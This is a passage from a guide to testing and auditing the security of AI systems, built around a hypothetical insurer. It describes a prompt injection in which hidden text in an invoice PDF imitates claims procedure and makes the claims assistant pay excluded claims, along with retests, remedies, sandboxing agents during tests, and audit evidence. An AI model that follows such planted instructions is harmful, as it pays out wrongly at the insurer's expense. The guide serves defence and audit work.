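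The claims assistant needs the provider's API, so the insurer can't cut off the network completely. The insurer can instead route all traffic through one gateway that allows only that API, with a low spending cap. Before any agent starts, a person inside the environment should try to reach the live bank, the real claims database, another test run and the public internet. Every attempt should fail. The insurer should keep the test records on a machine the agents can't write to.

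Someone also has to be able to stop the test. In the university experiment, a researcher watched each agent throughout while the university's IT staff monitored the network. They could end the agent's program, shut down its machine or cut its connection, so they had other options if one method failed. They saw no agent leave its permitted scope.

### One finding from report to closure

Suppose the insurer's expert testers start work on 9 March, and one of them hides text that imitates the insurer's claims procedure inside an invoice.

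| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 11 March | The assistant pays an excluded water-damage claim in 3 of 50 uploads. The tester writes down the steps, the versions and the result. |
| 12 March | A second tester follows the steps 200 times and gets 14 payments, a reproduction rate of 7 per cent. The head of claims software becomes the owner, with a deadline of 26 March. Until then, handlers approve all water-damage claims that include a PDF. |
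| 19 March | Developers change the PDF reader so that it passes on only text that a person could see on the page. |
| 20 March | The original invoice fails in 200 uploads. The testers then hide the text in 30 other ways, and one of them, tiny pale grey letters, still works. |
| 24 March | The developers correct the reader, and the new version passes the retest and the release tests. |
| 25 March | A tester repeats the upload on the live system as a fictional customer, with the payment blocked. The hidden text no longer reaches the model. The insurer lifts the temporary rule, and the tester closes the finding. |

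The reproduction rate determines how large the retest must be. If a finding reproduces on 7 per cent of uploads, there is a 23 per cent chance that 20 uploads will all fail to reproduce it even if the developers have changed nothing. The retest needs 42 uploads to bring that chance below 5 per cent.

The rate also helps set the deadline. The insurer expects 2,000 hostile invoices a year, or about 5.5 a day. If all of them used this attack, the insurer would lose up to 192 euros a day and could reach its yearly loss limit of 10,000 euros in 52 days. A 14-day deadline limits the loss to about 2,700 euros, and the temporary rule reduces it further. A leak of claim files would justify closing the feature within the hour.

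Czarniak (2026), in *Demystifying AI Exploits*, cites a figure from his employer, the security firm Mandiant, that attackers exploit vulnerabilities on average seven days before a patch exists. The timing can vary widely between flaws, and an invoice trick at one insurer may stay unknown for months. Even so, the figure is a good reason to put a temporary safeguard in place on the day a serious finding is confirmed.

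Before closing the finding, the owner should find the root cause and check for it elsewhere. If the broker API uses a different PDF reader, brokers can still upload the same invoice. The Cloud Security Alliance's guidelines on fixing vulnerabilities recommend root-cause analysis, retests and automated alerts for flaws that return. Its guidelines for auditors call for a documented plan for audit findings, with timestamps, a status, an owner and evidence of completion. The same record works for a test finding, and auditors may later ask to see it.

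The insurer then adds two regression tests, which check that an old weakness has not come back. The first uploads the invoice and confirms that the hidden sentence is missing from the extracted text. It doesn't need a model, so it runs with the change tests. The second carries out the whole attack and runs with the release tests.

Regression tests provide little protection against new attacks. When Wallace and colleagues replayed the human attacks from the competition against GPT-5.6, every one failed. But new attacks that GPT-Red wrote for similar scenarios succeeded just under 4 per cent of the time against the model without the extra safeguards of a finished product.

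### Remedies when there is no code to patch

If the fraudster prints the false procedure on the invoice in ordinary black type, the PDF reader has to pass it on to the model. The payment check works as written, and the model still follows the text in 4 per cent of uploads. None of the code is wrong, so the insurer needs a remedy other than a code fix.

Narrower permissions are usually the best choice because testers can verify them with a forged tool call. The insurer could make the temporary rule permanent and let the assistant prepare water-damage claims but not pay them. This gives the handlers more work, but the attack alone can no longer trigger a payment.

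A filter for suspicious text is quicker to add but less reliable, as the attacks on published detectors showed. It can also disrupt ordinary work. In Nasr and colleagues' tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 74 per cent of its ordinary tasks without a filter and 39 per cent with one from Protect AI.

Retraining can address the weakness in the model itself. OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6 Sol. On OpenAI's hardest direct-injection test, the new model failed one-sixth as often as the company's best model from four months earlier, and OpenAI reports no loss of normal capabilities. But Wallace and colleagues warn that models trained on a small set of attacks can learn those particular patterns and remain vulnerable to others, so training on one invoice would not be enough. The insurer can retrain its own fraud classifier, but for the rented language model it can only report the attack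 to the provider and wait. Either way, the retrained model is a new version and has to go through the release tests.

If these remedies fail or cost too much, the insurer can remove the feature, for example by ending automatic payments for claims with uploaded invoices, or accept the risk through a signed waiver with an expiry date. If it accepts the risk, the attack should stay in the release tests, because a model change could raise the attack's success rate from the accepted 4 per cent to 40 per cent.

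### How many findings get fixed

The most detailed figures on how many flaws get fixed come from Cobalt, which sells penetration tests and benefits if buyers think their AI systems are insecure. *The LLM Security Blind Spot* reported in 2025 that organisations had resolved 21 per cent of the serious flaws Cobalt's testers found in language-model applications, compared with 69 per cent across all kinds of test. In 2026, *The AI Pentesting Pulse* put the share for AI at 38.4 per cent, still the lowest of any type of system, and the share for APIs at 77.3 per cent. Cobalt describes the AI figure as two unfixed flaws for every fixed one, but 38.4 per cent works out to about 1.6 unfixed flaws for every fixed one.

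AI findings are also more often serious. Cobalt rated 32 per cent of them high risk, compared with 12 per cent of all findings (Lagonsin, 2026, *AI flaws & supply-chain risks top new pentesting report*). The data cover more than 2,700 organisations, but these are Cobalt's customers, who chose to pay for a test, and firms that never test may fix even less.

The median time to resolve a high-risk AI finding rose from 19 days in 2025 to 36 in 2026, while the share of findings resolved rose by 17 percentage points. Help Net Security's *We know GenAI is risky, so why aren't we fixing its flaws?* suggested that the quick fixes in the earlier data probably reflected easier flaws. If teams have since begun to fix harder ones, the median would rise even though security had improved.

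Organisations also differ widely in how quickly they fix findings. Cyentia's *State of Pentesting Report 2026* (2026), produced with Cobalt from more than 16,500 tests of all kinds, found that the best teams resolved half their high-risk findings in 10 days, while the slowest tenth took 249. At the slower pace, the invoice attack could cost the insurer almost 48,000 euros. Executives were also much more optimistic than the people doing the work about whether their firms met deadlines.

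A badly chosen measure can contribute to that gap. Suppose the insurer has ten serious findings, resolves four of them in about 20 days each, and leaves the other six open for 200 days. If it counts only resolved findings, its managers see a median of about 20 days. The monthly report should therefore also give the number of open findings and the age of the oldest.

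## How auditors check that the strategy exists and is applied

A customer or regulator who reads the insurer's monthly report on findings has little to compare it with. An auditor examines the evidence behind such reports and forms an independent opinion. Control A&A-02 in the AICM requires an independent assessment at least once a year.

### Existence, adequacy and operation

An auditor who checks AIS-05 has to answer three separate questions:

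- Existence: did the organisation have an approved strategy?
- Adequacy: would the strategy reveal the important weaknesses if staff followed it?
- Operation: did staff follow it throughout the period?

Suppose an auditor examines the insurer's year ending 30 September 2026. If a director approved the strategy on 2 September, it existed for only the last four weeks. If it leaves out the fraud classifier, it is inadequate even if staff follow it carefully. If the release tests stopped in May because the engineer who ran them left, staff applied the strategy for only part of the year, even if the tests resumed before the auditor arrived.

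Auditors use the term "operating effectiveness" to mean successful operation over a period. It takes the most work to establish, because no single document or demonstration can prove it. Effectiveness can also be a matter of degree. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditors Guidance Document STAR for AI Certification* (2026) includes a maturity model for scoring how well an organisation implements and manages the AICM's controls.

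### Four ways to collect evidence

Financial auditors have well-established definitions of their methods, and these carry over easily to security testing. *AS 1105*, a standard set by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), gives the definitions for audits of companies listed in the United States.

| Method | What the auditor does | Example at the insurer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
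| Inquiry | Asks people who should know | Asks the head of claims software who may skip the release tests | People may describe the intended process instead of the real one |
| Observation | Watches staff carry out a procedure | Sits beside a tester during one release | Covers one occasion, and people may take more care when someone is watching |
| Inspection | Examines records | Reads the test logs of 25 releases | Depends on who could create or edit the records |
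| Re-performance | Carries out the procedure independently | Sends the 80 forged tool calls again | Usually covers today's version only |

The table lists types of evidence from weakest to strongest, an order that holds in most cases. According to the PCAOB, inquiry alone cannot support a conclusion that a control works, and evidence that auditors obtain directly is more reliable than evidence obtained indirectly. Collecting more of the same weak evidence does not help much, because ten engineers who say that the tests always run may all have read the same policy.

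The best type of evidence can depend on the question. Dated logs from April are better evidence of whether staff ran the injection tests that month than a new run in November, which shows only that the tests work now. The auditor can also read the April logs and then repeat a few of the tests on the archived April version of the system.

The Center for Audit Quality (CAQ, 2019) warns that a signature on a review is little or no evidence that the review was effective. Suppose the insurer's head of claims ticked "results reviewed" for every release. The auditor could pick a release in which the rate of false promises rose from 3 to 4.5 per cent and ask what she did about it. An email in which she questioned the increase, with the developers' answer, would be much better evidence than the tick.

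### Audits and penetration tests

A penetration tester tries to break into a system, while an auditor checks whether the organisation tests and repairs it as the strategy requires. The two can reach opposite results. Testers might attack an insurer's claims assistant for a week without obtaining a wrongful payment, even though the insurer had released three versions without testing them. At another insurer that had followed its strategy all year, testers might find a new attack on the first morning.

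A penetration test examines one version in depth, while an audit covers a whole year of versions, mostly through records. Auditors can use penetration tests as evidence, and under A&A-02 the Cloud Security Alliance tells them to look for records of red teaming or penetration testing by independent specialists. The auditor should check the test report for its scope and the access the testers had, then trace its findings in the insurer's tracker.

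### Why the auditor starts with the inventory

Before choosing a sample, the auditor needs a complete list of the organisation's AI systems. A system missing from the list cannot be sampled, and it is also more likely to have gone untested, since the testers probably work from the same list.

The Cloud Security Alliance's secure development checks for model providers include this step, called "population verification". Auditors compare the inventory with training logs, model repositories and deployment pipelines. The AIS-05 checks for application providers have no such step, but PCAOB's general rule applies equally well to them. Under that rule, auditors should test whether information the company produces is accurate and complete, or test the controls that make it so.

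Each source of comparison reveals different omissions:

- Deployment records list software in live service, but may omit a tool that an employee runs from a laptop.
- API bills reveal calls to rented models. A charge under a key that belongs to no listed system points to an unlisted one.
- Model registries list the models that the organisation trains or runs itself, which never appear on an API bill.

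None of these would reveal AI features that a supplier added to software the insurer already uses, such as an email program. To find them, the auditor has to read contracts and suppliers' release notes.

To find systems missing from the inventory, the auditor has to start from the other records and look up each system in the inventory. Starting from the inventory and confirming that each listed system exists can find obsolete entries but not missing ones.

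### Check 1: the strategy and its five areas

The auditor requests the strategy with its approvals and version history, the threat model, the coverage matrix and a diagram of the system. To test coverage, the auditor follows one claim through the system and checks that the matrix includes every part the claim touches. The matrix needs to cover application logic, models, training data, APIs and user interactions. The auditor also checks the reason for each "not applicable" and looks for acceptance criteria, which the control requires.

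The insurer could pass with its six untested cells if it had recorded each as a finding, although the auditor might question how long the retrieval store can go without a test for planted facts. The insurer would fail if the matrix left out a row for training data because the data scientists regarded false labels as a quality problem.

### Check 2: tests in the release pipeline

For this check, the auditor uses the pipeline's configuration and its change history, a year of logs, and the list of people who can override a failed test. Working on a copy of the system, a developer submits a change at the auditor's request that removes the 500-euro payment check, and the pipeline should reject it. A change to infrastructure, such as one that lets more machines reach the payment service, should also start tests.

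The auditor then matches every live deployment to a pipeline run. The matching has to start from the deployment records, because a release that bypassed the pipeline does not appear in the pipeline's logs.

The pipeline passes if it rejects a planted fault and has a test run for every deployment. In a typical failure, the tests report errors, but someone has configured the pipeline to continue anyway. The auditor should also ask for failed runs. If a year of releases produced none, it is more likely that the tests cannot fail than that the developers were unusually careful.

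### Check 3: threats specific to AI

The auditor requests the attack texts, the detectors used to determine whether an attack succeeded, and the transcripts. The threats listed in the check, such as prompt injection, are only examples, so an auditor at the insurer should also request the fraud classifier's evasion tests.

Besides reading the attacks, the auditor runs a few of each kind against a deliberately weakened copy of the assistant, where they should succeed. This checks the detector, because a broken one would record every attack as unsuccessful. The insurer passes if the simulated bank pays and the detector reports the payment. It fails if its 200 injection attempts caused no payment because the test copy had no payment tool.

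### Check 4: tracking of results

The auditor needs the raw test logs and an export from the system staff use to track findings. The auditor picks ten failures in the logs and looks for them in the tracker, then picks ten entries in the tracker and looks for the original logs. Starting only from the tracker would miss failures that nobody entered. The auditor should make the exports personally or watch someone make them, since an employee can easily leave a filter on and export only the open findings.

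The insurer's finding from March would pass because the log contains 14 wrongful payments in 200 uploads, and the tracker has the same figures with the versions and an owner. The insurer would fail if two of the ten failures existed only as messages in the testers' chat, because nobody would be responsible for fixing them.

### Check 5: repairs and better controls

The auditor asks for the closed findings with their dates, owners, code changes and retests, along with any waivers. To test a fix, the auditor repeats the original attack and some variations of it on a copy of the current version. Under A&A-06, the Cloud Security Alliance expects auditors to confirm that the organisation verified its fixes after deployment, so a finding should stay open until someone has checked the live system.

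To pass this check, a developer must improve its controls as well as fix the finding. After the hidden-text attack, a PDF reader that drops all invisible text counts as an improvement, while a rule that blocks the tester's exact sentence barely does. The March finding passes, with 200 clean uploads, 30 variations and a test on the live system. A developer who closed the same finding after one clean upload would fail, because an attack that worked only 7 per cent of the time would usually fail on a single upload even without a fix.

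### Check 6: standards and periodic review

The auditor examines the minutes of reviews, the strategy's earlier versions and the mapping from the insurer's tests to a standard such as OWASP's Top 10. The auditor also lists the year's incidents and major changes, then looks for their effect on the strategy. For the related control on security policies, the Cloud Security Alliance suggests service tickets and minutes of change meetings as evidence that a review followed a significant change.

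Suppose the insurer added a tool in June that emails customers. The insurer would pass if the June review added tests for sending data out. If only the cover date changed between versions of the strategy, and it still named a language model that the insurer stopped using in January, the insurer would fail. The mapping can also go out of date when OWASP publishes a new edition of its list.

### The audit of the insurer

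The insurer's inventory lists 12 AI features. It counts each function that uses a model separately, so nine of the 12 belong to the claims assistant. The other three are the fraud classifier, the brokers' pre-check and the letter model. The deployment records list 14 features, including two that the inventory omits. One sorts incoming email by urgency and has been live since February. The other has translated brokers' letters since May. The API bill shows charges for both, under two keys that the inventory does not mention. Neither feature has a row in the coverage matrix, although outsiders can send text directly to the email sorter.

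The auditor next examines releases. The insurer made 300 during the year, and the auditor chooses 25 at random from the deployment records. For each, the auditor reads the test log and looks up which findings were open on the release date. Twenty-four are in order. The other went live on 14 August with an open high-severity finding and no waiver. The finding was that a handler's approval of a large payment remained valid after someone changed the account number.

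The auditor was fairly lucky to find it. If 5 per cent of releases skip the gate, each sampled release has a 95 per cent chance of being in order, and the chance that a sample of 25 contains at least one that skipped is:

1 − 0.95^25 ≈ 1 − 0.28 = 72 per cent

| Share of releases that skip the gate | Chance that a sample of 25 finds one | Chance that a sample of 59 finds one |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 22% | 45% |
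| 5% | 72% | 95% |
| 10% | 93% | 99.8% |

The formula assumes a very large number of releases. With only 300, the figure rises from 72 per cent to about 74. In more than a quarter of such audits, the auditors would still find nothing and could wrongly conclude that the gate always works.

The auditor also cannot conclude from the sample that the August release was an isolated mistake. One exception in 25 is 4 per cent, but the 95 per cent upper bound on the rate across all releases is about 18 per cent. The auditor therefore looks for the cause and learns that the developers had used the emergency route, which exists for urgent security fixes, to launch an ordinary feature before a holiday weekend. The auditor then examines all eight other releases that took that route during the year and finds two more with serious open findings and no waiver. The PCAOB does not count such a targeted selection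 as sampling, and the result, three failures in nine emergency releases, cannot be projected to the remaining releases.

Software could also compare all 300 release dates with the dates on which findings opened and closed. The PCAOB mentions automation as a reason to examine everything instead of a sample. But the comparison would miss a serious finding labelled "low", so the auditor still has to read some of the records.

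The report contains two findings:

| | Incomplete inventory | Releases without a waiver |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | The strategy applies to every AI feature in live service | No version with an open high-severity finding goes live without a signed waiver |
| Evidence | 14 features in the deployment records, 12 in the inventory, and no security tests of the other two | One of 25 sampled releases, and two more of the nine that used the emergency route |
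| Consequence | The email sorter has read strangers' messages since February with no test for prompt injection | From 14 to 26 August, a thief could have redirected a payment that a handler had approved |
| Action | Test both features now, and compare the inventory with deployment records and API bills every month | Make the pipeline demand a waiver number, and review each emergency release the next working day |
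| Owner | Head of claims software | Head of claims |

The auditor concludes that the strategy existed all year and was adequate for 12 features but did not cover the other two. The auditor also concludes that the gate did not operate reliably on the emergency route. These conclusions hold even if no thief exploited either gap, because the auditor was checking whether the insurer followed its strategy.

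### Repeating attacks when the results vary

Unlike a financial auditor recalculating a sum, an auditor who repeats an attack on a language model may get a different result, even if the original result was recorded accurately.

Suppose the auditor wants to check the March record of 14 wrongful payments in 200 uploads, or 7 per cent, and repeats the upload 50 times on the archived version. If the true rate is 7 per cent, about 95 per cent of such repeats will produce between one and seven payments. Three payments would be consistent with the record, while 15 would suggest that the conditions differed or that the record is wrong. The range should be somewhat wider because the 7 per cent is an estimate. The auditor needs to choose the number of runs and the acceptable range in advance, because otherwise any result can look like confirmation.

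A record with no successful attacks is harder to check. The insurer released a version after 299 different attacks caused no payment, which put the upper bound on the attack success rate at 1 per cent. The auditor then tries 50 new attacks of the same kind, and one works. The insurer may still have reported its test honestly, since a version with a true rate of 0.5 per cent would pass that test 22 per cent of the time. But one success in 349 attacks raises the upper bound to about 1.4 per cent, so the version no longer meets the criterion. The auditor should report the successful attack as a finding about the system, separately from the conclusion that staff ran the test properly.

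Nobody can repeat the original test if the provider has withdrawn the language model that the insurer used in March. The auditor then has only the transcripts and the results on the current model. At a conference session covered in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, said that reproducing a test may require a model's parameters, and that testing an agent's model alone can miss the effect of the software around it. The insurer should therefore archive its instructions, tools and filters with each result, even though it cannot archive the rented model.

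### Skills

An audit of AIS-05 usually needs a team, or one auditor with access to a specialist, because auditors and machine-learning specialists can miss different problems. An auditor with a background in finance might accept a report that the fraud classifier caught 90 per cent of false claims both before and during an attack. A machine-learning specialist would ask whether the attack had altered the claims, since a gradient attack on decision trees leaves them unchanged. But the specialist might sample releases from the pipeline's own log, which omits any that bypassed the pipeline. A general security auditor is probably enough for a housing association with a purchased chatbot.

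The insurer may offer the auditor a report by testers it hired. PCAOB's rules on specialists who work for the audited company exclude information technology, but they are a sensible model. The auditor considers the specialist's skill, then examines the data, assumptions and methods behind the result. The more the company can influence the specialist's judgement, the stronger the evidence the auditor needs. If the insurer chose the testers' scope and left out payments, their clean report provides little evidence about wrongful payments.

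### Independence and access

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists expertise and independence as requirements for evaluators of the company's models. To count as independent, evaluators cannot own shares in Anthropic. At the insurer, a consultant who wrote the testing strategy should not audit it, and the head of claims software should not decide whether the auditor gets next year's contract.

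An independent auditor can verify little without read-only accounts for the logs and the tracker, a copy of the system to attack, and private conversations with testers. If staff choose which 25 releases to hand over, the calculation for a random sample no longer applies.

Under Anthropic's arrangement with METR, announced on 15 October 2026, six METR employees received company equipment, office space and access to internal tools similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to EconoTimes. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in predefined categories and decides what falls into them. These categories include customer data, legally privileged material and information about model architectures (Сизов, 2026, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*). METR may say publicly whether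 it considers a redaction justified, as long as it does not reveal the redacted content. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic does not pay METR for the work, and that METR accepts no donations from AI companies or their employees (*应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限*, 2026).

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI speeds up the company's own research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR disclosed this and listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss. When a committee of the British Parliament asked about the redactions, Anthropic refused to provide the full report because the information was commercially sensitive and could help other developers. White (2026) accepts in the company's reply, *METR’s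 Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR’s work".

Critics also question METR's independence. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff and close social ties to people at AI companies, and that Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority. Gyges quotes METR's own disclosure of those ties and doubts that the rules for accountants would allow them. The objection about authority is the most serious, because Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank examiners working inside large banks, and a bank cannot dismiss its examiners. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* states that METR has not meant to claim that it has audited anything.

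METR's task also differs from an AIS-05 auditor's because METR judges how large a risk is, often without an agreed standard, while the insurer's auditor compares the insurer's conduct with a written control. Anthropic's access terms are still a useful model. Brokers will read the audit report, so the insurer has good reason to leave out working attacks and customers' names, and it can agree on those categories with the auditor before the audit. The auditor should see the material in full and be free to report that something is missing and whether the conclusions depend on it. The insurer could improve on Anthropic's terms by letting someone outside the company settle disputes over what belongs in a category.

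### From "passed the audit" to "is secure"

A customer who learns that the insurer passed its audit may conclude that the claims assistant is secure. That conclusion needs five premises:

1. The audit covered every AI feature.
2. The strategy covers every threat that matters.
3. The tests find a weakness if there is one.
4. Staff ran the tests and fixed what they found throughout the year.
5. Neither the system nor the attacks have changed since.

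An audit best supports the premises about coverage of features and the work of staff, but even that support is limited. Comparing records revealed two unlisted features but could have missed one inside purchased software. Even if a sample of 25 releases shows no exceptions, up to 11 per cent of all releases could still have skipped the gate. The auditor can compare the strategy's threats with published lists, but those lists omit attacks not yet invented. The premise about change may become false within days, when the provider replaces the language model.

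The premise about the tests is the weakest. It is nearly true for the payment cap, because forged tool calls give the same result every time, but it is false for prompt injection, where 299 failed attacks show little about whether a skilled attacker who adapts would succeed. Auditors cannot fix this by doing more work, because that would only give better evidence that staff ran the tests.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) discusses the risk that people lose control of AI. She considers outside verification valuable, but points out that companies do not yet make standardised claims that outsiders can confirm or refute, and that there are no settled methods for measuring the risk. Security testing is further along, because auditors can check claims such as "no automatic payment exceeds 500 euros per claim". A claim such as "the assistant resists prompt injection"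 is harder to check, much like the claims about risk that Cotra describes.

The best argument for audits is that they can check whether the insurer keeps finding and fixing weaknesses, although they were never meant to show that a system is secure. Customers depend mainly on this continuing work because the insurer releases a new version more than once every working day, and a penetration test of one version cannot establish that the work continues. Audits also find problems that testers have no reason to look for. For example, no attack on the claims assistant would have revealed the email sorter. Staff who expect an auditor to read the logs also have a reason to run the tests in a busy week.

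This reply is convincing as long as the auditor examines the quality of the tests as well as the paperwork. Otherwise, staff will learn that they can pass an audit by producing good records of poor tests. A broker choosing between two insurers can treat a pass as a reason to believe an insurer's test results, but still has to read the results to learn how well the insurer's system resists attack.

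## What certificates, standards and laws require and prove

The insurer can give an auditor access to its own logs, but the company that supplies its language model is unlikely to do the same for every customer and is more likely to send a certificate. How much the insurer can conclude from the certificate depends on who did the examination and what they examined.

### Four kinds of assurance

| Kind | Who does the work | What a customer can conclude about the supplier's testing | What remains unknown |
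|---|---|---|---|
| Self-assessment | The supplier answers a questionnaire | What the supplier claims to test | Whether the answers are true |
| Management-system certificate | A certification body audits how the supplier runs its security or AI work | The supplier has a process for managing risks, including a way to follow up problems | Which attacks anyone tried, and how many worked |
| Attestation report | An independent accountant examines a list of controls | The listed controls met the stated criteria | Anything outside the list |
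| Product test | Testers attack one version of the product | How that version withstood those attacks | Other attacks and later versions |

A management system is the set of policies, responsibilities and reviews an organisation uses to run part of its work. ISO/IEC 27001 is the international standard for information security management systems, and ISO/IEC 42001 is the one for AI management systems. *CSA STAR for AI & ISO/IEC 42001*, a comparison by the audit firm Linford & Co, describes 42001 as a certifiable management-system standard and the AICM as a framework of security controls.

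A supplier could hold a 42001 certificate and still sell a model that follows hidden instructions in one invoice out of ten. The certification auditor examines how the supplier manages such risks but does not have to test the model. Before relying on the certificate, the insurer should ask which products it covers, how the supplier verifies and validates its models, what result counts as a pass, and whether anyone on the audit team could judge a model test.

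The best-known attestation report is SOC 2. A Type II report covers a period of time and describes the accountant's tests and any exceptions, so a customer learns more from it than from a certificate that gives only the standard, the scope and the dates. But if none of the listed controls concerns prompt injection, a clean report provides no evidence about prompt injection.

### STAR for AI

The Cloud Security Alliance (2025) launched the STAR for AI programme in October 2025 to show customers how an AI service meets the AICM. It launched with two levels and a public registry.

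For Level 1, a supplier completes the AI-CAIQ, a questionnaire based on the AICM's controls, and publishes its answers. No outsider audits them. The supplier can also submit the answers to Valid-AI-ted, a service in which a language model scores them within minutes and gives feedback on each control. The fee is $595 for up to ten attempts in a year, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's price list.

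A supplier that passes gets a badge, which the Cloud Security Alliance (2025) says reflects benchmarks for completeness, clarity and governance maturity. Elsewhere it describes the service as assurance that the organisation has reached "a robust security baseline". The method cannot support that conclusion, because the language model analyses what the supplier wrote about its controls and does not test them.

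Level 2 has changed since its launch on 20 November 2025. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Understanding STAR for AI Level 2* (2025), a supplier originally needed an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, a completed AI-CAIQ and a Valid-AI-ted score. Outside auditors had therefore examined the management system, but the supplier assessed its own testing strategy under AIS-05, and software scored its answer.

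In March 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance published guidance for certification bodies that treats STAR for AI certification as an extension of an ISO/IEC 27001 or 42001 audit. Under it, auditors score the AICM's controls themselves. The alliance's *Demonstrate Trusted AI Security with STAR for AI* now offers one route that builds on 27001 without requiring 42001, and another that builds on 42001. It also mentions extending a SOC 2 engagement to cover AI.

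Two suppliers with the same Level 2 badge may therefore have provided quite different evidence. One may have had its AI management system audited but not its individual AI controls, and the other the reverse. The insurer should check when and by which route each supplier reached Level 2, and which version of the questionnaire it answered, since the first Level 2 suppliers answered a version older than AICM 1.1.

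Few companies reached Level 2 in the programme's first months. Microsoft and Zendesk were the first two, and Andesite, a security company, became the third on 28 January 2026, according to BriefGlance's *Andesite AI Secures Cloud Security Alliance AI-STAR Level 2 Certification*, a summary of the company's news. In May, Security Boulevard's *Frameworks Don't Build Trust. Adoption Does* (2026) reported that Anthropic and Sierra had also submitted to the registry, but it listed only Microsoft and Zendesk at Level 2. More may have followed. Because so few companies have the certificate, not having one is weak evidence against a supplier.

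A registry entry can also combine several listings. The Cloud Security Alliance's entry for Andesite shows both its AI certification and a self-assessment against the older cloud controls, and a hurried buyer could mistake one for the other.

The closest the programme comes to a product test is a separate certificate, AIUC-1, for companies that build AI agents. It includes quarterly red-teaming, and the Cloud Security Alliance has added companies that hold it to the registry. A customer still needs the red team's scope and results, because the certificate alone does not show whether the testers attacked the functions the customer will use.

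### ETSI EN 304 223, provision by provision

*Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223, 2025) sets out 13 principles for securing AI. ETSI, a European standards body for telecommunications and computing, adopted the standard on 8 December 2025 and gave national standards bodies until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse it.

The standard assigns duties by role. Developers create or adapt a model or system, and System Operators deploy one. The insurer is both, because it built the claims assistant and runs it. The model provider is a Developer. "Shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. Principle 9, on testing, has six provisions:

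| Provision | What it covers | Force |
|---|---|---|
| 5.2.5-1 | Developers test every model, application and system they release, as part of a security assessment | Shall |
| 5.2.5-2 | System Operators test before deployment, with the Developers' support | Shall |
| 5.2.5-2.1 | Both use independent security testers with relevant technical skills | Should |
| 5.2.5-3 | Developers share their findings with System Operators | Should |
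| 5.2.5-4 | Developers check that outputs do not let anyone reverse engineer non-public parts of the model or its training data | Should |
| 5.2.5-4.1 | Developers check that outputs do not give users unintended influence over the system | Should |

Three provisions under other principles add to these. Provision 5.1.3-2 requires Developers to tell System Operators about AI security threats the Developers cannot resolve. Provision 5.2.3-3 requires firms to re-run evaluations on released models they intend to use, so the insurer could not rely entirely on its provider's report. Provision 5.4.1-2 recommends that Developers treat a major update as a new version and test it again.

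Principle 9 has only two mandatory requirements. It does not set a number of attacks, a frequency or a pass mark, and a firm could meet both requirements with a fairly shallow test. A provider must tell the insurer about threats it cannot resolve, but it could conform without sharing its other test findings, because provision 5.2.5-3 is only a recommendation. If the insurer wants those findings, it has to require them in the contract. ETSI points assessors to a companion document, TS 104 216, for guidance on checking conformity.

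### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, applies to systems that the Act classes as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, these systems must have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle. Paragraph 5 requires them to be resilient against outsiders who try to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, providers must take measures against data poisoning, poisoned pre-trained components, evasion, flaws in the model and attacks on confidentiality.

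The Act's rules on risk management mention testing, but Article 15 does not. In practice, a provider can hardly show that a classifier resists evasion without attacking it. The compliance guide *Article 15*, from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, lists recording reports of robustness tests among the actions that demonstrate compliance.

The article gives no figure for an "appropriate" level and leaves the European Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in these requirements and in the separate provisions for general-purpose models, which would cover the insurer's rented model.

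Older guides may give the wrong date. Most high-risk obligations were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law took effect on 27 July, less than a week earlier, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports. The current dates, given by artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*, are:

- 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment;
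- 2 August 2028 for AI in products that fall under the EU safety laws listed in Annex I.

The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), partly attributes the burden on companies to delays in preparing technical standards. Annex III covers pricing and risk assessment for life and health insurance but not household claims handling, so Article 15 probably will not apply to the claims assistant. The insurer could still use paragraph 5 as a checklist for its fraud classifier.

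### NIST's drafts and the change from "AI" to "SI"

NIST is preparing two sets of voluntary guidelines, and neither is final. The first is the Cyber AI Profile, which applies NIST's general cybersecurity framework to AI. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) is a preliminary draft published in December 2025. Comments closed on 30 January 2026, and NIST's *Cyber SI Profile* page gives the status as "Reviewing Comments".

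The draft gives a good reason to repeat tests: it may be impossible to predict the effect of a change to a model without making the change and testing the result. It also recommends red teaming and coordinated tests with model and data suppliers.

Its clearest advice on release decisions is to run adversarial tests and block deployment if safety or quality drops. This advice appears in the column on using AI for cyber defence, so an insurer that read only the column on securing AI systems would miss it.

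The second set consists of overlays that adapt SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls, to particular kinds of AI. In January, NIST (2026) released an annotated outline for predictive models. It proposes vulnerability scans at deployment, after significant changes to the model or pipeline, and at intervals based on risk. NIST may add other controls, including penetration testing. The outline also comes close to setting acceptance criteria, because NIST does not expect organisations to deploy models that miss their own quality metrics, which can include resilience against known types of attack.

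NIST planned to publish the first full drafts by the end of June 2026 and finish the series in 2027. But its *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* page, updated on 20 October, still has only the January outline. NIST tells organisations to borrow "as many – or as few" suggestions as apply to them.

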